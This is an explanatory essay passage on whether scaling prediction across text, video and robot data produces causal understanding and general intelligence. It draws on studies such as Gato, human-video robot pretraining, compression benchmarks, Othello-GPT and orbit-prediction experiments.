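A more precise version of the objection says that recordings can't distinguish causes from effects. Suppose a model watches 100 clips of covered pans:

| | Water boiling | Water not boiling |
|---|---|---|
| **Lid rattling** | 40 clips | 10 clips |
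| **Lid still** | 10 clips | 40 clips |

One explanation is that rattling makes water boil. Half of all lids rattle, and the water boils in 80 per cent of pans with rattling lids and 20 per cent of the others. Another is that boiling makes lids rattle. The water boils in half of all pans, and the lid rattles on 80 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the others. Both explanations predict exactly the numbers in the table, so they have the same loss, and more clips of the same kind would not show which is right.

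The two explanations predict different results when somebody shakes a lid by hand. If rattling causes boiling, the water should be boiling 80 per cent of the time. If boiling causes rattling, shaking the lid has no effect on the water, and the figure stays at 50 per cent. Video helps a little by showing which event came first, but one event can precede another without causing it, as a barometer's fall precedes a storm.

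The usual reply is that recordings are full of other people's interventions. Suppose 20 more clips show a cook shaking the lid, and the water is boiling in ten of them. The correct explanation then fits the new clips far better:

0.5²⁰ ÷ (0.8¹⁰ × 0.2¹⁰) ≈ 87

So the model can learn the direction of cause and effect just by watching. But people usually act for a reason. If cooks mostly lift the lid when a pot is about to boil over, the clips will link lifting the lid with boiling over, and the model may wrongly conclude that the first causes the second.

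In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues tested how far this reply holds. They created small artificial worlds, each with five variables, A to E, and different causal links between them. In each world, an expert program set every variable in turn, recorded the effects, and used the results to raise one chosen variable. The model learned only by predicting the program's actions.

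D never affected E in any of the training worlds. The researchers then let the model act in new worlds where D lay on the strongest route to E. It experimented, found the link and earned nearly the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's strategy better than they matched simple rules based on correlation. But it had to act in the new worlds, not just observe them.

They also gave Chinchilla, which had trained only on text, a written version of a similar puzzle, in which it had to find out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture mattered. After four worked examples that included explanations or reasoning, it could solve new puzzles even when the answer was a feature that had never mattered in the examples. It could not do this without the explanations or reasoning. A video of a cook explaining why the heat has to come down may therefore teach a model more about causes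 than silent footage would.

These results show that a model trained on recordings can learn to investigate causes, but they don't show that ordinary video would teach it to. The worlds had at most ten variables, and the expert tested every variable that mattered, which people in ordinary videos seldom do. Lampinen and colleagues expect models that also act during training to learn more reliable strategies.

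### Gato and actions as tokens

If recorded actions can teach this much, a developer might treat action as one more modality. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, described an early attempt at DeepMind, a model called Gato. Its vocabulary had 32,000 tokens for text and 1,024 more for continuous quantities, such as the turning force on a robot's joint. The program scaled each quantity to lie between −1 and 1 and divided that range into 1,024 equal bins. A value of 0.25 goes into bin

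(0.25 + 1) ÷ 2 × 1,024 = 640

and becomes token 32,000 + 640 = 32,640. Gato predicted these tokens just as it predicted words, and the program turned them back into forces.

Gato, a single network with 1.2 billion parameters, learned 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images, chatting and stacking blocks with a robot arm. It scored above 50 on more than 450 of them, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the performance of a specialist program.

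Evidence that the tasks helped each other was mixed. Reed and colleagues further trained a smaller version of Gato on four tasks left out of its earlier training. Earlier training on images and text alone helped with collecting apples in a realistic 3D world, made no difference to balancing a pole, and made the model worse at a simulated assembly task. On the Atari game *Boxing*, a network with no earlier training beat every pretrained version.

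The best evidence of transfer came from a real robot, though the transfer was from one stacking task to another. In Gato's training data, robots had only stacked red blocks on blue ones. After 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, Gato succeeded 60 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for a network trained only on those demonstrations.

Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind and one of Gato's developers, responded to a sceptic on Twitter: "It's all about scale now! The game is over!" Henney (2022), in *Scaling False Peaks*, compared this to a climber mistaking a lower peak for the summit. The claim was less sweeping in context, since Ulanoff, in *Game of Tweets*, points out that de Freitas also listed computing efficiency and better memory as missing. LeCun replied that some fundamental concepts were missing too, according to Loukides (2022), in *Closer to AGI?*

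Larger versions of Gato performed better, but Reed and colleagues showed this mainly for tasks in the training data. Gato was also a weak test of embodiment. A real robot supplied only 980 million of its about 1.5 trillion tokens of control data, or less than 0.07 per cent. And Gato was trained to imitate recordings of other programs, so it did not learn from its own actions during training.

### How little robot data there is

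Later developers started with models already trained on web data. *Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025) explains that RT-2's developers coded robot actions as tokens and trained existing vision-language models on them. Researchers call the result a vision-language-action model. Open X-Embodiment, a collaboration between robotics laboratories, pooled recordings from many kinds of robot so that one model could learn from all of them.

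Even so, robot recordings are scarce. *HumanScale* (2026) mentions a model trained on 20,000 hours of them, which is as much video as people upload to YouTube in 40 minutes. At Epoch AI's rate of 22 tokens a second, it comes to

20,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 22 tokens ≈ 1.6 billion tokens

Qwen3 trained on more than 20,000 times as many tokens of text. Even at 6,144 tokens a second, the highest rate considered earlier, the robot recordings would equal about 1 per cent of Qwen3's data.

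Unlike the web, though, this stock can grow quickly if someone pays for it. A thousand people each steering robots for 2,000 hours a year would record two million hours. Filming people's own hands would be cheaper.

### What robots learn from watching people

For *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues recorded about 14 hours of people doing four household tasks with cameras on their heads and wrists. The researchers worked out the hand movements from the video and treated the people as another kind of robot. When they added this data to related robot recordings, success at tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar home rose from 32 to 71 per cent. No robot recording showed eggs being sorted by colour, but accuracy at that task rose from 57 to 78 per cent.

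The human recordings helped only if the model had already trained on varied robot data. With no robot data, or only a quarter of the available variety, adding the recordings did not help. This somewhat supports the embodiment objection, since the model apparently had to train on data from robot bodies before it could learn from human ones.

But that may be true only when there is little human video. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model on 20,854 hours of human video paired with estimated hand movements. As they increased the video from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, the error in predicting people's hand movements fell along an almost perfectly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the hours. Robots also completed more of their tasks, which included unscrewing bottle caps and drawing liquid into a syringe. The model had seen no robots before its final training,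 which used 20 to 100 demonstrations per task.

In *Open-HumanWAM*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a world-action model on up to 50,000 hours. According to NVIDIA's *Pretrained to imagine, fine-tuned to act*, a world-action model starts from a model pretrained on video and predicts both what will happen and what the robot should do. In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested world-action models and vision-language-action models with the same data. *LAPT-Scale* (2026) compared two ways of labelling the human actions. The company Dyna Robotics used the most hours, training its DYNA-2 model on over a million. The table gives the robots' success after further training on robot data. DYNA-2's scores come from topicqueue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*.

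| Study | Hours of human video | Success with least video | Success with most video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, simulated tasks in altered surroundings | 100 to 50,000 | 21.5% | 42.9% |
| Yuan and colleagues, vision-language-action model | 18 to 1,850 | 38.3% | 43.8% |
| Yuan and colleagues, world-action model | 18 to 1,850 | 39.6% | 45.4% |
| *LAPT-Scale*, estimated hand movements | 0 to 5,000 | 55% | 55% |
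| *LAPT-Scale*, codes inferred from video | 0 to 5,000 | 55% | 85% |
| DYNA-2 | 1,000 to 1 million | 20% | 53% |

The tasks differ, so only comparisons within a row or between rows from the same study mean much. Some differences are also small. Yuan and colleagues' gains are about 13 or 14 extra successes in 240 attempts, which could be partly luck.

As with image recognition earlier, success mostly rises with the logarithm of the amount of data. In Ma and colleagues' results, each tenfold increase in video adds about eight percentage points to the success rate. At that rate, going from 43 to 90 per cent would take over 40 billion hours of video, more than 15 times everything uploaded to YouTube in ten years. The trend probably wouldn't hold that far, but it suggests that video alone is a slow route to reliable robots.

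Other changes helped more. Ma and colleagues reached 68.9 per cent with the same 50,000 hours by adding some human video recorded with wrist cameras and training longer on robot demonstrations. A version that also had 14,600 hours of robot recordings in its pretraining, along with pictures of the desired result, reached 84.6 per cent.

An hour of human video can still be more useful than an hour of robot recordings. In another of Ma and colleagues' experiments, pretraining on 1,000 hours of human video gave better results than 5,000 hours of robot recordings, after the same final training on robots. The human video probably covered a wider range of tasks and places. Human video also helped robots learn faster. With ten demonstrations per task, their success rate in familiar surroundings rose from 34.5 per cent without human video to 50.1 per cent after 5,000 hours of it.

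### Whether video is enough without the movements

Most of this video came with estimates of how the hands moved. To find out how much those estimates matter, Ma and colleagues trained models on the same 1,000 hours with and without them. In altered surroundings, the model that learned only to predict video succeeded 3.6 per cent of the time, compared with 16.3 per cent for a model that had movement estimates for half the footage. Training longer on video alone hardly helped.

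This suggests that a robot needs a record of actions as well as their visible results, though the record may not have to consist of hand positions. In *LAPT-Scale*, codes inferred from changes in the video worked better than estimated hand movements, perhaps because the estimates contain errors. DYNA-2, which Dyna Robotics describes as trained on pure video, could not turn a key in a lockbox after 100,000 hours of video but succeeded 90 per cent of the time after a million. Video without movement labels may therefore work, but only in much larger amounts.

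A small amount of video can help a model that has already learned how robots move. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) reports that a model pretrained on video and robot data improved by over 42 per cent, in relative terms, on unfamiliar tasks after training on 10 to 20 minutes of video showing people or another robot doing them.

Fine finger movements are harder to learn from video. When Yuan and colleagues increased the human video a hundredfold, error in predicting the position of a robot's wrist fell by 10 to 20 per cent, but errors in wrist rotation and fingertip position did not consistently fall. Yuan and colleagues suggest that small mistakes in tracking hands hide these movements, and that human and robot fingers need different adjustments when they touch something. Zheng and colleagues' robots did learn delicate tasks with over ten times as much human video, so more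 data may help, although a camera doesn't record how hard a hand is squeezing.

### What remains of the embodiment objection

The robot results weaken the claim that physical skill requires interaction from the start. These robots learned mostly from recordings of people, and the robot demonstrations usually showed a person steering the machine or a program controlling it. Very little of their skill came from their own trial and error. The shortage of robot data is also less serious than it looked, because human video can replace much of the data robots would otherwise have to provide.

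The objection is stronger for unfamiliar tasks. Ma and colleagues compared 14 models on RoboDojo, a benchmark that includes some tasks the robots had not practised. The best model completed 3.6 per cent of those. They note that some systems outside this comparison do better on the benchmark overall. The team's own model did better on real robots, also on tasks it had not practised. Adding 45,900 hours of human video to its robot data raised its success rate across 20 tasks from 20 to 30.5 per cent. This is useful progress, but still far from a person's competence in an unfamiliar setting.

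Spiegel's claim about intelligence as such remains largely untested. The robot studies measured success at robot tasks, so they can't show whether learning from actions would help a model understand a mechanic's notes or form a new concept. A direct test would let one model choose its own actions and train an identical model on recordings of everything the first one did and saw. If the first model then learned unfamiliar tasks, including non-physical ones, from fewer examples than the second, that would be good evidence that a model has to act as well as watch.

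## Whether intelligence follows from prediction at scale

Pretraining teaches a model only to predict its data. The final step in the argument for multimodal scaling is therefore the claim that a model that predicts well enough must come to understand what it predicts.

The argument is easiest to see with arithmetic. Suppose a model has to predict the digits that follow "48,213,907 × 71,550,268 =". There are about 8,000 trillion pairs of eight-digit numbers, so no dataset could list all the answers, and a model that gets unseen problems right must be able to multiply. Supporters think the same is true of other text. For example, to predict the commentary on a chess game well, a model would have to follow the game.

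Ilya Sutskever gave the best-known example in a 2023 conversation with Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang. *Can LLMs Reason by Predicting the Next Word?* quotes the conversation at length. On the last page of a detective novel, the detective gathers the characters and announces who committed the crime. To predict the name, a model has to use the clues and the characters' intentions, and Sutskever thinks this takes "a fair amount of reasoning".

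### Prediction as compression

A more general version of the argument starts from the fact that a model that predicts a text well can also compress it. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, used a method called arithmetic coding, in which the sender and the receiver have copies of the same model:

1. The sender takes the numbers from 0 to 1 and gives each possible first token a slice as wide as the probability the model assigns to it.
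2. The sender keeps the slice for the actual token, divides it in the same way for the next token, and carries on to the end of the text.
3. The sender transmits a binary number that lies inside the final slice. The receiver runs the same model, checks which slice contains the number at each step, and recovers the tokens.

If the model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the final slice is 1/64 wide, and it takes about 6 bits to specify a number inside it. In general, apart from a bit or two of rounding,

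code length in bits = −Σ log₂ p(token i | all the tokens before it)

The average number of bits needed to encode a token using a model's predictions is the training loss calculated with a base-2 logarithm instead of a natural one, so a loss of 0.69 equals one bit. Training a model to predict text is therefore the same as training it to compress text.

The best way to compress data is often to find out what produced it. A thousand measurements of a falling ball take much less space as a law of motion and a starting height than as a list. Newport's *When it Comes to AI* describes an essay by James Somers that treats thinking as using a "compressed model of the world" to predict what will happen.

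Delétang and colleagues tested how well a language model compresses data other than text. They compared Chinchilla, which was trained almost entirely on text, with conventional compression programs and with small models trained only on Wikipedia. The figures are the compressed size as a percentage of the original, so a figure above 100 means the data got bigger.

| Data | LZMA2, the best conventional program | Chinchilla | Small models trained on Wikipedia |
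|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 23.0% | 8.3% | 17 to 31% |
| Patches of grey photographs | 57.9% | 48.0% | 185 to 216% |
| Recorded speech | 29.9% | 21.0% | 131 to 228% |

(The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4 per cent for images and 16.4 per cent for speech, which don't match its detailed results.)

Training on a large amount of text had evidently taught Chinchilla to find patterns in unfamiliar kinds of data. But each patch had only 2,048 pixels, and a program can compress such a patch using only the fact that neighbouring pixels have similar brightness. When the researchers used Chinchilla to complete half-finished photographs row by row, the results were incoherent.

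The percentages also leave out the size of the model. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes, and each dataset was one gigabyte. With the model included, the compressed file is about 140 times the size of the original. This matters less for Chinchilla's own training text, which came to about 5,600 gigabytes at four bytes per token. The model is 2.5 per cent of that size, so it can't have stored the text word for word.

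Later work supports part of the argument. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang et al., 2024) compared about 30 language models and found a correlation of about 0.95 between how well they compressed text and their average benchmark scores. The evidence that training on one kind of data helps with another looks weaker. *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (Heurtel-Depeiges et al., 2024) trained small models on text, images and audio. The models could beat conventional compression programs even when their own size was counted as part of the compressed data, but they generally did badly on kinds of data they had not been trained on.

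### How much the murderer's name is worth

The compression formula also shows how strongly training rewards a model for solving the murder. If there are eight equally likely suspects, the name costs log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A model that has worked out the answer pays almost nothing. In a book of 100,000 tokens, solving the case lowers the average loss by

3 bits ÷ 100,000 tokens = 0.00003 bits per token

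Wu and colleagues' fit put the lowest achievable loss on ordinary text at about 1.83 nats, or 2.6 bits, per token. At that rate the whole book takes about 264,000 bits, and solving the murder reduces that total by one part in 88,000. Their matched models, trained with and without images, differed in loss by as much as 0.128 per cent, which is over a hundred times larger than that reduction. A researcher therefore could not tell from average loss alone whether a model can solve the murder.

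A model can save far more bits by learning other things. If learning the author's style saves just 0.01 bits per token, that comes to 1,000 bits over 100,000 tokens. The model can also save most of the 3 bits for the murderer's identity without reasoning from the clues. Suppose it has learned that the murderer is seldom the first suspect and often someone helpful. If these patterns raise the probability it assigns to the murderer from 1/8 to 1/2, it saves 2 of the 3 bits. Good mysteries should make this harder, since, as *Modeling Fair Play in Detective Stories* (2025) explains, the rules of the genre require a story to be coherent but still challenge the reader.

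Supporters make the good point that training corrects individual errors rather than the average. When the name appears, the model gets as large a correction as it would for any other 3-bit mistake. The same kind of reasoning also helps it predict court reports, medical histories and bug reports. And once a model has learned grammar and style, most of the remaining reductions in loss are difficult to achieve, so a tiny fall in loss late in training could reflect a large gain in ability.

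This reply makes the argument more plausible, but it also implies that much of the understanding comes as the loss approaches its floor, where each further reduction takes the most training.

### Form, meaning and the Othello board

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a model can't learn what words mean from text alone, however well it predicts. They imagined two people on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which replies usually follow which messages, and starts impersonating one of the people. It manages small talk, but when the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

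Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 a question about bears and sticks and got useless answers. Later models give sensible ones, which suggests that how much a model can learn from text depends on what the text covers. This doesn't refute their argument, because the web is full of advice about bears, while the octopus in their thought experiment had read only small talk. Bender and Koller also accept that a model could learn some meaning from data that connects words to something else, such as pictures, so their view supports the information argument.

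The board game Othello provides a cleaner test, because researchers know exactly what produced the data. They trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that a second network, called a probe, could read the position of every piece from the model's vectors. It also reports that when the researchers changed the vectors to flip a piece, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

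The first probes were complex enough that they might have computed the board position themselves instead of reading it from the model. Later researchers could read the position with just a linear formula, as long as they labelled each piece "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that the formula is over 99 per cent accurate. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all had learned the layout of the board.

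Othello-GPT therefore built a model of something it had never observed, just by predicting symbols. This is strong evidence against the view that prediction can only produce surface patterns. Othello is an easy case, though, because the list of moves fully determines the board, whereas a written description of a scene leaves most of it out. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation to predict moves, but argues that calling this a world model doesn't show that Othello-GPT understands the world.

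Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether models trained on Othello would use the board position when learning a new task. They gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the models further on a small sample. A model that relied on the position should give the same answer for two games that reach it. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 and one with no Othello training scored 0.71.

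They also trained models to write out the board. The models often got some squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently had the same legal moves as the right one. The models had learned as much of the board as they needed to predict the next move.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) offers an explanation. Training directly strengthens whatever helps predict the next token. A model learns about the other squares only indirectly, because they will matter for later moves or because it handles them with the same parts of the network that it uses to predict the next token. The murder mystery has the same problem, since a model learns most readily what reduces its prediction error most and soonest.

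### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues' other main experiment concerned planets. In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also covers falling apples and tides:

force ∝ mass of planet × mass of sun ÷ distance²

The researchers wanted to know whether a model that could predict orbits would also arrive at Newton's laws. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences, or 20 billion tokens. Its predictions explained over 99.99 per cent of the variation in planets' positions in new solar systems.

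They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. On five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas. All were wrong, and three left out distance. When the researchers repeated the procedure with a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

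Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the model's data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token. At the start of training, the model treated neighbouring bins as no more related than distant ones. It never fully learned which bins were close together, so it could not measure distance accurately.

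In a simpler test with one oscillating coordinate, Liu and colleagues fitted a formula for how well a model learns the order of the bins. The formula implies that using a tenth as many bins helps about as much as using 14 times more data. Image codes may cause a similar problem, since two nearly identical patches can have codes that start out unrelated.

Liu and colleagues then gave a model the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. What the model learned depended on how many past positions it was given. The figures show how much of the variation in each quantity a linear formula could recover from the model's vectors.

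| Past positions visible | Force (Newton) | Shape of the ellipse (Kepler) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | About 90% |
| 100 | About 90% | 99.8% |

So a transformer can represent gravitational force just by learning to predict. But the model with the longer context, which relied on Kepler's ellipses, made better predictions, because fitting a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise than calculating the force from two points. If the developers had chosen the model with the lower error, they would have chosen the one that used ellipses.

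This result is a problem for the claim that better prediction leads to deeper understanding, because it shows that a shallower rule can predict a narrow set of data better than the true law. It doesn't show that the same would happen with broader data. Knowing that orbits are ellipses doesn't help predict how an apple falls, how a tide rises or how a rocket flies, and a model that had to predict all of these might do best with a single law. That would be a good reason to train on more kinds of data, but none of these experiments tested whether it happens.

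### Why predicting text went further than predicting video

Researchers tried to build intelligent systems by predicting video before they tried predicting text, according to Sergey Levine, a roboticist, Berkeley professor and co-founder of Physical Intelligence. Yet text prediction led to useful general systems first. In June 2025, Levine published an essay on the blog *Learning and Control* about why this happened.

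In *Language Models in Plato's Cave*, on the forum Hacker News, latentnumber (2025) quotes the essay's explanation that language models may copy the results of human thinking rather than learn about the world as people do. People observed the world, worked out which things mattered and wrote down their conclusions. A model that predicts their writing can reproduce much of this thinking without having to learn how to do it from raw experience, a short cut that video doesn't offer.

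In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, a podcast interview with Patel, Levine gave the example of a camera pointed out of a window, recording clouds, water, cars and people. He said one could spend decades learning to predict the clouds and never get to the people. Text, by contrast, has "already been abstracted into those bits that we as humans care about".

Understanding makes up a much smaller share of what a model can gain from predicting video than from predicting text. Suppose a video shows a stack of plates starting to wobble, and a model that understands balance saves 3 bits by predicting which of eight ways they will fall. At one megabit a second, a low rate for streaming, ten seconds of video take 10 million bits, nearly 40 times as many as the entire detective novel. The 3 bits saved are less than one part in 3 million of that total. This small share is one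 reason to predict abstract summaries instead of pixels, as LeCun recommends.

Levine's account also fits the results on transfer. If text contains the results of human thought, training on text should help with pictures more than training on pictures helps with text, and researchers have found that it does. The images that helped most with written questions were pages from scientific papers, which people had also made to explain something.

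On this view, the information argument is only partly right. Video captures physical information that is hard to put into words, as Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position*. But a model also has to pick out the useful part, and people have already done most of that selection for text. More video might therefore improve reasoning only a little until developers find a better way for models to learn from it.

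Some video, like text, records the results of human thought. A film of a carpenter cutting a joint, for example, shows movements shaped by years of practice. Training on video also takes a lot of compute, which could partly explain why progress has been slower. Levine is fairly hopeful about robots because a robot has a job to do, and that goal determines what it attends to. Someone who watches a year of assorted sport and is only then told to play tennis will have learned less than someone who knew from the start.

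### What pretraining does not explain

François Chollet judges intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, and by that standard good predictions alone are weak evidence. In 2019 he introduced a test called ARC, in which each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. The rules vary from puzzle to puzzle, so memorised answers don't help.

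ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle test, reported that GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 per cent in 2024, despite far more pretraining. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 76 per cent, and 88 per cent with much more computing. It had trained on many of the public puzzles, which probably helped, but the main change was that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason at length before answering.

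By November 2025, companies were spending more computing on reinforcement learning than on pretraining, according to what Sutskever had read on Twitter. This makes it hard to say what prediction alone has achieved. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model already does at least occasionally. A model that solves one problem in a million will almost never receive a reward, but if pretraining raises that rate to one in ten, the model can improve quickly. A success that depends on both methods isn't evidence that either would be enough alone.

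Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks pretraining is the wrong place to start. In a September 2025 interview with Patel (*Richard Sutton*), he argued that language models predict what a person would say, not what will happen. In his view, people have models of the world, and a language model only mimics people. He thinks the foundation of intelligence is learning from experience, by trying something, seeing the result and adjusting, and he regards language as a "small veneer" on top of what humans share with squirrels.

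Patel replied that imitation gives a model a good starting point for learning from experience. Sutton agreed that this could work in principle, but said that researchers who start with human knowledge tend to get stuck with it, and that more scalable methods eventually overtake them.

Sutton's distinction is less sharp than it sounds. Othello-GPT was trained only on players' moves, yet it learned a model of the board. *From Tokens to States* (2026) treats language models as a special case of world models, in which all observations and actions are tokens. Sutton's objection about learning on the job is stronger, because an ordinary language model's parameters don't change when a user's reply shows that it was wrong. In a later conversation, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton estimated that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence.

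If Sutton is right, more modalities won't fix the problem, because even a million hours of video are still a record of what happened to somebody else. This argument is close to the embodiment objection.

Sutskever has also become more doubtful about pretraining. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". One of his examples was a coding assistant that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. A 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction as much data as a model and knows much less, but would not make such mistakes.

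Sutskever thinks today's models are like a student of competitive programming who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. He compared this student with one who practises for only 100 hours and also does well, whom most people would expect to have the better career.

This doesn't contradict the detective novel argument, because prediction could produce real understanding and still need far more data than a person does. But if multimodal data such as video only adds more training data, like extra hours of practice for the first student, the model will gain knowledge and still need many examples to learn something new.

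### The proofs and the freelance work of 2026

AI systems have since done things that are hard to explain as imitation. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof, and a version in the proof-checking language Lean, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The same month, Anthropic described in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* how one of its models, without human input, had found the core of a method for solving 3-SAT, a famous logic problem, much faster than most experts thought possible.

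No one had written down these answers, so the models can't have copied them. The proofs refute the idea that systems that start from text prediction can only repeat or lightly rearrange what people have written. They also count against a strong reading of Sutskever's remark, at least in mathematics, where models have gone far beyond the competition problems developers once tested them on.

The proofs are weaker evidence that prediction alone leads to general intelligence, because they are easy to check and so suit reinforcement learning. Sutton had already argued in 2025 that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is very different from learning how the physical world behaves. The proofs also don't show how much practice the models needed, which Chollet would want to know.

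The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects, including animation, architecture and product design, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. That is a remarkable sixteenfold rise in 13 months on work that has no proof checker.

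Neither result shows how much multimodal training contributed. Training on images may have helped even with the proofs, which consist of symbols, because leading models train on images as well as text. Nobody has published the same attempt by an otherwise identical model trained without images. Many of the freelance projects require a model to work with pictures, so some visual training was probably necessary. But between 2025 and 2026 developers also changed the size of their models, the text they trained on, their reinforcement learning and the tools their agents could use.

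Anthropic's own comparison suggests that these other changes mattered a great deal. In it, Claude Fable 5.2 scored nearly twice as high as Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which both scored about 21 per cent even though they belong to families of models that accept images.
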